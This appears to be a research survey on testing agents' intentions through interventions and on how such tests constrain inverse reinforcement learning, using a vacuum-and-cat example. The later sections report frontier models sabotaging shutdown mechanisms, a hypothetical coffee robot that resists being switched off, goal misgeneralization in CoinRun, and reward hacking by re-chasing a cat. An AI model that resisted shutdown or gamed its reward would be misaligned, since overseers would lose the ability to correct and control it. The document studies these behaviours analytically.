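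Their example is an algorithm that recommends programmes. The viewer is in the mood for comedy or for drama, each with probability one half. The algorithm knows which, and can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The viewer watches anything that is addictive or fits the mood, and the algorithm gets 1 if the viewer watches and 0 otherwise. Suppose it always shows addictive content. If the viewer were going to watch anyway, any other policy would be just as good, so the algorithm intentionally causes the viewer to watch. (This works only if the reference set leaves out the policy of matching the viewer's mood. That policy also earns 1 every time, so it is as good as the addictive one before we guarantee anything, and no non-empty set is minimal.)

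Suppose the viewer sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm more watch time than any ordinary evening. The algorithm cannot influence whether this happens. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's Definition 4.8, an agent intends a particular value only if no other possible value is better. The night-long session is the best possible result, so the algorithm intends that session. It does not intend ordinary watching, even though it chose the addictive content to get ordinary watching.

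Definition 6 reverses both conclusions. Suppose the viewer falls asleep on 10 percent of evenings, a night-long session is worth 10, and the other evenings are divided equally between comedy and drama. Always showing addictive content is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, and always showing comedy is worth 0.45 + 1 = 1.45. If we guarantee watching on the drama evenings, the value of always showing comedy rises to 1.9, the same as for addictive content. Guaranteeing the night-long sessions adds nothing, since they happen under every policy. A comparison with always showing drama gives the same result for the comedy evenings. So the algorithm intentionally causes watching on comedy and drama evenings, but not the sessions in which the viewer is asleep.

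However, the requirement to use as few settings as possible causes a new problem. Suppose the cat can hear on 90 percent of days, whatever the state of the filter. Then the filter is clear on 72 percent of days when the cat can hear and 8 percent when it cannot, both measured as shares of all days. Guaranteeing a clean floor on the first group of days alone makes doing nothing worth 0.72 × 3 = 2.16, which exceeds 1.4. The second group is never needed to reach 1.4, and is not enough by itself. So under Definition 6 the person does not intentionally cause a clean floor on days when the cat cannot hear, even though the person doesn't care about the cat. The problem disappears if the modeller leaves the cat's hearing out of the background factors, so the verdict depends on how finely the modeller divides the possible settings, as well as on the choice of variables.

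Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the causal graph has a path from the decision through that outcome to something the agent values. A learner who knows the graph can therefore rule out some intentions, such as warming the vacuum cleaner's motor when nothing the person values depends on its temperature. For any graph with such a path, the agent intends the outcome under some equations, but the learner cannot conclude from the graph alone that the person wanted the cat out.

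### Replacing utilities with a change of policy

Ward and colleagues build the behavioural version on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent on this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

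A policy oracle is a function that gives the policy an agent would adopt under each intervention on its environment. For the person who only wants a clean floor, it gives "vacuum" in the unchanged room, "do nothing" if a cleaning service guarantees the floor, and "vacuum" if the neighbour has taken the cat. For the person who only wants the cat out, the last two policies are swapped. The oracle lists only what the agent would do, not its utilities, and we could in principle fill it in by experiment.

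Definition 13 keeps the structure of Definition 6 but replaces the inequality with a change in policy. Let π be the policy that the oracle gives in the unchanged environment. The agent behaviourally intends the outcome of O in setting e if the oracle gives a policy other than π once we guarantee a minimal set of outcomes that includes O in e. As before, a set is minimal if guaranteeing fewer outcomes, or guaranteeing them in fewer settings, would leave the policy unchanged. For the person with c = k = 3, the experimenter would have to guarantee both the clean floor and the absent cat to see the policy change.

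The behavioural definition also has no reference set, since the agent can switch to any policy it is able to carry out. This removes the seemingly arbitrary choice of reference set in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, but brings back the problem that choice had solved. Under the behavioural test, the philanthropist Daniel intends to support the schools but not the clinics, because he can switch to program 2. An experimenter would first have to take program 2 away from him to get the more natural answer that he intends both.

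Any change of policy counts, whatever its reason. If the person catches a cold in the week the neighbour has the cat, the vacuuming stops and the test gives the wrong answer. Someone who vacuums on 30 days in 100 also has a policy that involves chance, so a single day without vacuuming is little evidence that the policy has changed. An experimenter would have to compare how often the person vacuums when the cat is home and when it is away, over enough days for colds and holidays to average out.

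### When the two definitions agree

An agent behaviourally intends an outcome exactly when it subjectively intends it, under two assumptions (Theorem 14). The first is that the policy oracle is robustly optimal, meaning that under every intervention the agent adopts a policy with the highest possible expected utility. The second is that the agent follows π rather than an alternative only if π is strictly better, so it does not follow π when the two are tied.

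To prove this, suppose first that the agent switches from π to π′ when we guarantee the outcomes in Y, but that it had no subjective intention. Then the inequality in Definition 6 fails, so U(π) is greater than U(π′; Y as under π in W). Guaranteeing the outcomes that π would have produced anyway does not change the value of π, so in the changed environment π is still worth U(π), which is more than π′ is worth there. The agent has therefore switched to a worse policy, which contradicts robust optimality.

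For the other direction, suppose the agent subjectively intends the outcome, so that π′ is at least as good as π once we guarantee Y. If π′ is strictly better, π is no longer optimal, and a robustly optimal agent has to drop it. If the two are equally good, the agent drops π in favour of π′ by the rule for ties. In both cases its policy changes, so it behaviourally intends the outcome.

In the living room example, the rule for ties matters if vacuuming takes no effort. If c = 3 and k = 0, vacuuming is worth 3, and so is doing nothing with the cleaning service in place. The person subjectively intends a clean floor, because a tie satisfies the inequality, but might keep vacuuming out of habit, which the rule excludes. Kenton and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the agent has a fixed order of preference among equally good policies. This prevents switches for no reason, but if vacuuming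 comes before doing nothing in that order, the person keeps vacuuming and the experimenter misses the intention.

The proof also assumes that the reference set contains whatever the agent switches to. If the person also owns a broom but we compare vacuuming only with doing nothing, the two definitions can disagree. With c = k = 3, the person subjectively intends both outcomes relative to doing nothing. But once the neighbour takes the cat, sweeping is as good as vacuuming, so the person picks up the broom and behaviourally intends only the cat's absence.

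The bigger assumption is robust optimality, which requires the agent to respond correctly to every possible change, including changes that never happen in practice. It is hard to think of a person or machine that meets this requirement. Ward and colleagues say only that ascribing intention this way becomes more appropriate the better the system can be described as a rational agent. They don't show how wrong the test can be about an agent that is only approximately optimal, which anyone testing a real person would need to know.

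### The agent has to know about the change

Suppose the neighbour quietly takes the cat on Tuesday morning while the person is getting the vacuum cleaner out. The person vacuums as usual, thinking the cat is still on the sofa, so an observer learns nothing about whether they wanted the cat out. If the neighbour had announced on Monday that the cat would be away all week, vacuuming on Tuesday would have been informative.

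*Reasoning about Causality in Games* distinguishes between pre-policy interventions, which agents know about when they choose their policies, and post-policy interventions, which they cannot adapt to. The distinction depends on what the agent knows when it decides, not on the order of events. In the paper's example, workers decide whether to go to university and a firm decides whom to hire. If a lottery sends workers to university and the firm knows this when it sets its hiring rule, a degree is no longer a sign of hard work, and the firm's best rule is to offer everyone a job. If someone forces a worker to go and the firm doesn't know, the firm keeps its old rule. A test of intention needs a pre-policy intervention, because under a post-policy one the agent's policy stays the same whatever the agent wanted.

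Kenton and colleagues represent this by giving each variable in the model a second variable for its mechanism, the rule by which its causes determine it. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which has cheese, and chooses to go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If the experimenter changes the rule so that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change chooses left.

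The mouse can find this out by playing many rounds, because an intervention on a mechanism applies in every round and gives the mouse time to adapt. An intervention on an ordinary variable moves the cheese in a single round, after the mouse has settled on its policy. A silencer secretly fitted to the vacuum cleaner is like the intervention on a mechanism. The person vacuums as usual on the first day, but after a week of watching the cat sleep through it, a person who wanted the cat out will probably have given up. A learner would be misled if it took footage from the first day, rather than from the following month, as the result of the test.

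Changing mechanisms can also separate ends from means, which a guarantee test treats alike. Kenton and colleagues check whether an agent still responds to changes in a variable when nothing downstream depends on it. The mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so its position was only a means. In the living room, we would first make the cat's movements independent of the noise and tell the person, then offer a loud machine and a silent one. Someone who used the noise only to drive the cat out would use neither machine, while someone who enjoys the noise (worth 3) would vacuum only with the loud one.

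This test also helps with the person from the previous section who both enjoys the noise and wants the cat out, each worth 3. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the cat's departure counted as a side effect unless the modeller added a variable for enjoyment. Suppose we give this person a cat that leaves when it is quiet and stays when there is noise. Vacuuming is then worth 3 − 1 = 2 and doing nothing is worth 3, so the person stops vacuuming, even though they enjoy the noise as much as before. We can therefore tell that the cat's departure mattered too, without adding a variable.

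Kenton and colleagues' procedure requires a very large number of experiments. They prove that it finds the decisions and the things the agent values, but the proof assumes that the experimenter can give every variable any rule relating it to its causes, and that the agent responds optimally each time. Interventions this varied are hard to arrange, and a learner that only watches demonstrations cannot make even ordinary ones.

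### Agents that ran past the coin

Ward and colleagues applied their definition to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The experiment comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin, which ended the episode. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

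The coin and the end of the level always coincided in training, so the reward could not distinguish between them, just as the footage of the living room cannot distinguish the clean floor from the absent cat. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level went on to collect coins throughout the level.

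An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the randomized levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The study suggests that the standard agent did slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. Counting collected coins alone would have greatly overstated the agent's interest in them.

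Ward and colleagues conclude that the first kind of agent did not intend to get the coin, because it kept running when the experimenters placed the coin directly in front of it. They conclude that the second kind did, because it changed course for the coin. The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is not quite the test in Definition 13. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places rather than directly in front of the agent, and moving a coin does not guarantee that the agent gets it. To guarantee that, they would have had to give the agent the coin whatever it did, and then watch whether it still ran to the right. This is awkward to do because getting the coin ends the episode. Moving the coin does separate two goals that used to coincide, which is enough to show that the first kind of agent was not looking for coins wherever they were.

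An intervention can rule out one goal without showing what the agent was pursuing instead. Langosco and colleagues considered two possibilities, moving right and moving to the wall, and tested them using a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it ran straight through and kept going right. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. So even within one trained system, the actions and the estimates suggested different goals.

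There are two further reasons to be careful about the word "intended" here. First, the coin was visible on the screen, but Langosco and colleagues note that the agent may not have recognized it in an unfamiliar place. The behavioural test does not distinguish an agent that is indifferent to a change from one that does not understand it. Second, training was over, so the rule from screen images to actions could not change. Kenton and colleagues would therefore not generally call the policy an agent. On their account, the agent is the training process together with the policy it produces, because training in a different environment would have led to a different policy. That larger system did adapt to where the coins were. Whether anything in CoinRun "intended" to get the coin thus depends on whether we fill in the policy oracle by moving the coin after training or by training a new policy for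 each arrangement.

### Telling a language model that the outcome is certain

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They intervened by adding a sentence to the prompt. A user who might be having a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 tells the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user adds that an ambulance is already on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin, with a warning about allergies. GPT-4 changed its answer once medical help was certain, which Ward and colleagues take as evidence that it intended the user to get that help.

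In another case, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to eat for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed and stopped hinting when the user suggested a banana unprompted, but kept steering towards bananas when the user suggested an apple, which shows that naming just any fruit was not enough to make it stop. They then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and moved on to "banana" once this had worked, as an agent would if getting the user to say "monkey" were an intended means.

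These are single conversations, and the researchers had to judge when two answers differed enough to count as a change of policy. The conversations are better seen as early illustrations of the method than as measurements of GPT-4's intentions. But an advantage of using a prompt, compared with the neighbour and cat examples, is that the agent reads about the change before it answers, so the intervention is always pre-policy if the agent believes what it reads.

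The method failed when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. By Definition 13, GPT-4 had therefore intended the user to learn how to make C-4, because it stopped translating once that outcome was guaranteed. That conclusion is hard to believe, since GPT-4 refused as soon as the user mentioned the explosive.

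Ward and colleagues offer two readings. The first is that GPT-4 did not realize what the instructions were for until the user added a sentence naming C-4. That sentence changed its beliefs, and it had not intended to teach anyone about explosives, just as the man in Chisholm's puzzle had not intended to run over his uncle. The second is that GPT-4 understood the instructions from the start, but the mention of C-4 shifted its balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The sentence then changed its goals, and it may have intended the original translation to teach someone to make explosives.

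On either reading, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. An intervention in a causal model fixes the outcome without changing the agent's other beliefs or its desires, but a message is rarely so precise. If the neighbour says, "I'll take the cat this week, the noise terrifies the poor thing," the person may stop vacuuming out of pity until they have bought a quieter machine. The test would then count the cat's departure as intended, even though the person had only just learned that the cat was suffering. A control message can help. The neighbour could mention the cat's terror without offering to take it, and the user could tell GPT-4 that the text is about C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If these messages change the behaviour just as much, the guarantee did not cause the change.

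More recent studies of why language models resist shutdown run into the same difficulty. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so they could finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was, and on where it appeared. Surprisingly, the models obeyed it less often in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, than in the user's message.

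In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined why one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, resisted shutdown. They report that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal, and that the resistance vanished when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown had priority. They took this as evidence of a misunderstanding rather than a drive for self-preservation. A commenter suggested that the model might instead see that staying on is useful for many goals, but not find this reason strong enough to override an explicit order. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but did not end it.

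The results for Gemini fit both readings because a new order of priorities changes the model's goal. Similarly, if we asked the person to put the cat's comfort before a clean floor and they stopped vacuuming, we would learn that they are considerate, but not why they used to vacuum. A guarantee test would leave the shutdown instructions unchanged and tell the model that another program will finish the task whatever happens. If the model then allowed the shutdown, finishing the task had been its reason for resisting. If it still resisted, it either had another reason or did not believe the message.

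## What the result of an intention test says about the reward

If the cleaning service has already done the floor, vacuuming is worth c + k − 1 and doing nothing is worth c. Ignoring ties for now, k must be greater than 1 if the person still vacuums and less than 1 if they don't. A learner can use either inequality on the reward weights without deciding how to define intention.

### Three inequalities and four regions

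Vacuuming in the unchanged room shows that c + k > 1. If the neighbour has taken the cat, vacuuming shows that c > 1 and stopping shows that c < 1. On a graph with c on the horizontal axis and k on the vertical axis, the rewards that explain the footage lie above the line c + k = 1. The lines c = 1 and k = 1 divide this area into four regions, and the two tests together show which region contains the person's reward.

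| Region | Floor clean in any case | Cat out in any case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the clean floor intended: c > 1, k < 1 | stops | vacuums | c = 3, k = 0 |
| Only the absent cat intended: c < 1, k > 1 | vacuums | stops | c = 0, k = 3 |
| Each outcome needed: c < 1, k < 1 | stops | stops | c = 0.7, k = 0.7 |
| Each outcome sufficient: c > 1, k > 1 | vacuums | vacuums | c = 3, k = 3 |

The region where the person needs both outcomes is a small triangle with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The other three regions are unbounded. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's Definition 4.4, people in the last two regions intend both outcomes, so the verdict contains less information than the test results. The difference matters to a household robot because, once a cleaning service takes over the floor, a person with c = k = 0.7 no longer has any use for vacuuming, but a person with c = k =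 3 still wants the cat out.

With three outcomes there are cases in between. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, wants her friends to think well of her and wants the tax deduction. She wouldn't donate for only one of these benefits. Suppose donating costs her 1. If each benefit is worth 0.4 to her, she stops donating when any one is guaranteed whether or not she donates, because the other two are worth only 0.8. If each is worth 0.6, she stops only when two are guaranteed. She intends all three benefits in both cases, and we can distinguish the cases only by the pattern of test results.

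Guaranteeing both the clean floor and the absent cat gives no inequality on c and k. Vacuuming is then worth c + k − 1 and doing nothing is worth c + k, so the person should stop whatever the weights are. This test is useful for checking the model, because someone who carries on must have a reason to vacuum that we left out, such as enjoying the noise.

### The rewards that fit the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning uses inequalities of the same kind. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterizes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, a set that later papers call the feasible set. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive their condition for the case where the reward depends only on the state. In every state, the recorded action must lead to states whose average value is at least as high as for any other action.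 The value of a state is the total reward expected from there under the recorded policy, with less weight on later rewards. Since values are weighted sums of rewards, each comparison between two actions gives a linear inequality. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of these inequalities because it makes every policy optimal.

If every day in the living room starts with a dusty floor and the cat in, today's choice has no effect on tomorrow, and the condition reduces to c + k ≥ 1. (We can rule out c = k = 0 only because we already know that effort has a weight of −1.) The feasible set therefore contains all four regions. Ng and Russell's heuristic of preferring the widest margin over other policies doesn't identify the right region. The margin here is c + k − 1, so if we cap both weights at 3, the heuristic selects c = k = 3 for all three people described at the start, none of whom intends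 both outcomes.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the feasible set for rewards that can also depend on the action and the next state. We can construct any reward in the set by choosing an arbitrary value for each state, then choosing rewards so that the optimal actions attain exactly that value and every other action falls short of it. Since the state values and the shortfalls can be almost anything, the set is very large.

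Intention tests shrink this set. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each piece of feedback as limiting the true reward to a set of candidates, so several pieces together limit it to the candidates those sets share. An intention test adds another piece of feedback, since it is a further demonstration by the same person in a changed room. Ordinary footage limits the reward to the area above the diagonal. The test with the clean floor limits it further to the area either above or below k = 1, and the test with the absent cat does the same for c = 1.

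Lazzati and Metelli also allow for a demonstrator who falls short of the best possible result by up to some amount t. This helps because Ward and colleagues' theorem assumes that the agent responds optimally to every change. If the person vacuums although the floor is clean, we can conclude only that k ≥ 1 − t, and if the person stops, only that k ≤ 1 + t. With t = 0.5, a person with c = 3 and k = 1.2 might do either, so the test cannot establish whether this person intends the cat's absence. It still gives a clear answer for k = 0 or k = 3. The test is therefore reliable for an imperfect agent only if the weight is far enough from the threshold, and we need some idea of how imperfect the agent is to know how far is enough.

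### Intended outcomes and rewarded outcomes

A learner cannot assume that every intended outcome is rewarding or that side effects do not affect the reward.

An agent can intend a means that carries no reward of its own. The person with c = 0 and k = 3 intends the noise, but only because it drives the cat out. A robot that put a positive weight on noise as well would have a reason to run a loud machine while the cat was at the neighbour's. *The Reasons that Agents Act* has a more worrying example, a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. It intends to get the beans, to operate the espresso machine and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready. If a second robot learned from the first and treated every intended outcome as valuable in itself, it would go on resisting shutdown when nobody wanted coffee.

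An outcome can also be rewarding without being intended. The person with c = 3 and k = 0.5 mildly enjoys the cat's absence, even though the cat's departure is a side effect. A learner that set k = 0 would therefore be wrong about what the person likes.

The test gives the same result for side effects that the person dislikes. With c = 3 and k = −0.5, vacuuming is worth 1.5, and the person vacuums in the ordinary room and when the cat is away, but stops when the floor is already clean. The person with k = 0 does the same, as does anyone with c = 3 and k between −2 and 1. Shutting the door so that the cat can't leave doesn't distinguish these people either, since vacuuming is then worth 3 − 1 = 2 to all of them.

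Suppose we also offer the person a quiet vacuum cleaner that cleans equally well and takes the same effort. The loud machine is worth c + k − 1 and the quiet one is worth c − 1, so the choice depends only on whether k is above or below 0. The person with k = −0.5 takes the quiet machine, and the person with k = 0.5 takes the loud one. The person with k = 0 might take either, so we should make two offers. If the quiet machine takes slightly more effort, say 1.1, only someone with k below −0.1 will choose it. If the loud machine takes 1.1 instead, only someone with k above 0.1 will choose it. A person who takes the easier machine both times has a k between −0.1 and 0.1, and so cares very little about the cat.

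The quiet machine also changes what counts as intended. Suppose the person with k = 0.5 still uses the loud machine, worth 2.5, when the quiet one is available and worth 2. If the cat were going to be out anyway, the quiet machine would also be worth 2.5. This tie satisfies Definition 4.4 with the quiet machine in the reference set, so the person now intends the cat's absence. The person's reward is the same as before, but the cat's departure is now intended rather than a side effect because it makes a difference to the choice. Intention depends on the available alternatives in a way that reward does not. To predict choices in a new room, a learner should therefore record the inequalities rather than the verdicts on intention.

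By Skalse and colleagues' general test, data are sufficient to answer a question if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same answer. The verdict "only the clean floor is intended" is not sufficient for a robot that has to choose between a loud and a quiet machine, because k = 0.5 and k = −0.5 would both produce that verdict, but the better choice of machine differs between them. For a robot that has only the loud machine, works in the same room and has to decide whether to vacuum, even the original footage is sufficient.

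Lazzati and Metelli measure how much reward a robot can lose in a new environment because of such ambiguity. They define the loss as the best achievable reward minus the reward that the robot's policy achieves. Suppose the robot knows that c = 3 and that k lies between −2 and 1. If it uses the quiet machine, the person gets 2, which is at most 1 less than the loud machine would give (when k is close to 1). If it uses the loud machine, the person could get up to 2 less than with the quiet one (when k is close to −2). The quiet machine is therefore the safer choice, but a robot that chose at random, using the quiet machine with probability 2/3, could reduce the worst expected loss from 1 to 2/3.

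Lazzati and Metelli recommend minimizing the worst loss over the whole feasible set. They note that most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary reward from the set and treat it as the true one. In the living room, such a method might settle on k = 0.9 and frighten the cat every day, even if the person misses it. Evidence is still better than caution, because once the person has chosen the quiet machine over the loud one, the robot knows that k isn't positive and can use the quiet machine with no loss.

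### Means and ends

So far the reward has had no term for noise. Let n be the value of the noise in itself, and suppose the person doesn't care about the floor. Vacuuming in the ordinary room is then worth n + k − 1. We want to find out whether the noise is a means, an end or both.

If a recording guarantees the noise, the cat leaves as well, so doing nothing is worth n + k and the person stops. If the neighbour guarantees the cat's absence, doing nothing is worth k and vacuuming is worth n + k − 1, so the person continues only if n > 1. Someone who just wants the cat out (n = 0, k = 3) stops in both tests, while someone who just enjoys the noise (n = 3, k = 0) stops only in the first. So testing the noise and then the cat lets us tell someone who uses the noise as a means from someone for whom it is an end.

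However, the inequalities are weaker than this description. A person who stops in both tests has n < 1 and n + k > 1, so k must be positive, but n could still be 0.5. The noise alone would not have been worth the effort, but the person may still like it.

The method fails for someone who values both a lot. With n = k = 3, the person stops when the recording plays and continues when the cat is away, just like the person with n = 3 and k = 0. The test with the recording gives the same result for every value of n and k, and we can learn only about n from the test with the neighbour's help. The same difficulty arises with the student who wants both good grades and a job. The person can reach the end only through the means, so we never see what they would do for the end alone.

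One solution is to give the person another way to get the cat out, such as a silent machine whose smell drives it away. Using the machine is worth k − 1, so a person with k = 3 uses it and a person with k = 0 doesn't. The cat from the previous section that leaves when it is quiet and stays when there is noise can also help, but it tests a different inequality. With that cat, vacuuming is worth n − 1 and doing nothing is worth k, so the person stops only if k > n − 1. If n = 3 and k = 1.5, the person continues, even though getting the cat out would have been enough reason to vacuum in the ordinary room.

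### Differences that never show in behaviour

Some differences between rewards would not show up however we changed the room. The simplest is a difference in scale, since doubling c, k and the cost of effort changes none of the person's choices. We avoided this problem by fixing the weight of effort at −1, so all the values in the example are in units of effort.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a less obvious case, potential-based shaping. We assign each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future.

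Suppose γ = 0.9, and the potential is 2 when the cat is out and 0 when it is in. The change adds 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 to the reward when the cat leaves, 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 for each further day it stays out, and 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 when it comes back. If the cat leaves today and returns tomorrow, the additions total 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0 after discounting. If it never returns, the daily losses of 0.2 add up to 1.8 after discounting, so the total is again 0. Taken one at a time, though, the additions could be mistaken for the rewards of a person who enjoys seeing the cat go and then slowly comes to regret it.

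This works for any potential because each step adds the potential of the new state and the following step subtracts it, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot change. This cancellation doesn't depend on the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A person with the shaped reward would therefore make the same choices as a person with the original one in a room with a deaf cat, a shut door or a silent machine, so every behavioural test of intention would give the same results for both.

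Ng and colleagues also prove a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping or positive rescaling can change the optimal policy. They trace some well-known bugs in reward design to additions that are not shaping terms. For instance, if a robot gets a reward of 1.8 each time the cat leaves and no penalty when the cat returns, it may learn to let the cat back in so that it can chase it out again.

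Shaping complicates the question of whether a means carries reward. A designer can use a potential to pay an agent in advance for reaching a useful intermediate state, and the agent's choices will be the same as if only the end carried reward. A learned reward that pays out when the vacuum cleaner comes out of the cupboard may therefore be a shaped version of a reward for a clean floor. We can't find out from behaviour which version is "really" in the person's head, but we also don't need to know in order to predict what the person will do. (A change in the person's patience would reveal a difference, because the payments in the example cancel only if γ = 0.9.)

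In the version of the example where every day is separate, the inequalities on c and k still hold after shaping. Skalse and colleagues require the potential of a final state to be 0, so if the day ends after one choice, shaping subtracts the same number from the rewards for vacuuming and for doing nothing.

### Differences that appear when the dynamics change

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes but chooses better actions more often, and the odds of choosing one action over another grow exponentially with the difference in their values. If the person in the living room follows this rule with a known level of randomness, how often they vacuum gives an equation for the reward rather than an inequality. At β = 1, for example, a person with c = 3 and k = 0 vacuums on 88 percent of ordinary days and on 27 percent of days when the floor is already clean. With k = −0.5, the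 figures are 82 and 18 percent. The learner could then tell whether the person is indifferent to the vacuum's noise or dislikes it but tolerates it, without testing what they do when offered a quiet vacuum.

This relies entirely on the assumed pattern of mistakes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational. They also prove that even with this assumption and unlimited data, the agent's policy determines the reward only up to two kinds of change, potential-based shaping and what they call S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution changes how the reward depends on the next state while keeping its expected value the same for each action in each state.

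Suppose the cat can hear on 90 percent of days. For a person with c = 3 and k = 0, vacuuming is worth 2 whether the cat leaves or stays. For another person, who would love to have both a clean floor and the cat's company, vacuuming might be worth 1 if the cat leaves and 11 if it stays. The average is again 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2, so the two people vacuum equally often. If the cat then goes deaf, vacuuming is still worth 2 to the first person but 11 to the second. The learner is even worse off if the cat can hear every day, as in the footage, because vacuuming then never leads to a clean floor with the cat still in the room, so any value for that result fits the data.

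Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity has no limit. If an action's consequences differ between the environment where the learner watched and the one where it will act, then for any number, some reward fits all the original behaviour and gives that action that expected value in the new environment. For example, suppose the new cat hears on only half of all days and we want vacuuming to be worth −5 there. We need rewards x if the cat leaves and y if it stays, such that 0.9x + 0.1y = 2 and 0.5x + 0.5y = −5. The solution is x = 3.75 and y = −13.75. We could replace −5 with any other number and still solve the two equations for x and y.

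Writing the reward as c × C + k × K − A doesn't prevent this. The last solution corresponds to k = 17.5 and c = −12.75, which describes a person who hates clean floors but will accept one to get rid of the cat. This seems absurd for someone who vacuums, but we reject it because of what we already know about people, since the recording is consistent with it. Watching the same person with the new cat would rule it out, which is how data from several environments can help.

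Skalse and colleagues note that their result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers narrower kinds of reward, for agents whose choices are similarly noisy. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, behaviour in a known environment determines it up to potential-based shaping, and more data of this kind can't narrow it down further. If the reward depends on the current state alone, behaviour can determine it up to a constant, but only if the dynamics rule out shaping, which they do if every non-constant potential would make the shaped reward depend on the action.

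The living room meets this condition. Vacuuming leads to "clean floor, cat out" from every state, and doing nothing leaves the state as it is, so the shaped reward is independent of the action only if every state has the same potential as "clean floor, cat out". A learner who knew how much effort reduces the reward could in principle work out how much the person values each state relative to the others. But the theorem assumes that the learner knows how the person chooses in all four states, and the footage never shows a day that starts with "clean floor, cat in" or "dusty floor, cat out", the two states that the cleaning service and the neighbour create.

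## What demonstrations from a single environment leave undecided

With enough footage, a learner could estimate to any precision how often the person vacuums on an ordinary day. To see how much this reveals about c and k, suppose the person is Boltzmann-rational, so that the log-odds of vacuuming (the logarithm of the chance of vacuuming divided by the chance of not vacuuming) are β(c + k − 1). Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person vacuums on half of all days whatever the result is worth, and as β increases, they choose the worse option less often.

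### One number from unlimited footage

Suppose the person vacuums on 88 percent of days. The logarithm of 0.88/0.12 is about 2, so β(c + k − 1) = 2. Someone who only wants a clean floor (c = 3, k = 0) would vacuum this often at β = 1, and so would someone who only wants the cat out (c = 0, k = 3). Someone who wants a clean floor but dislikes losing the cat's company (c = 3, k = −1) gains only 1 from vacuuming, but would vacuum just as often at β = 2.

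The rest of the footage doesn't help determine what the person wants. The likelihood of a recording, meaning the probability of getting exactly that recording, is a product with one factor for each day. Each factor is the probability that the person made that day's choice, multiplied by the probability of that day's noise, floor and cat given the choice. The second probability depends on the machine and the cat, so it is the same whatever the person wants. The first depends on the person only through θ, the log-odds of vacuuming. With p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), the likelihood of a recording with vacuuming on m of n days is proportional to p^m × (1 − p)^(n − m). Any given recording is therefore as likely from one person as from another with the same θ, even if their intentions are opposite.

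For a fixed β, this likelihood plotted over c and k forms a ridge that is flat along a line of constant c + k. More footage narrows the ridge but doesn't shorten it. The standard error of θ is about 0.3 after 100 days and about 0.03 after 10,000 days. A learner that knows β = 1 can then be confident that c + k is close to 3. But c = 3 and k = 0 still fit the footage exactly as well as c = 0 and k = 3, or c = 53 and k = −50. If the learner initially thought the floor was ten times as likely as the cat to be the motive, it would still give the same odds after ten years of footage.

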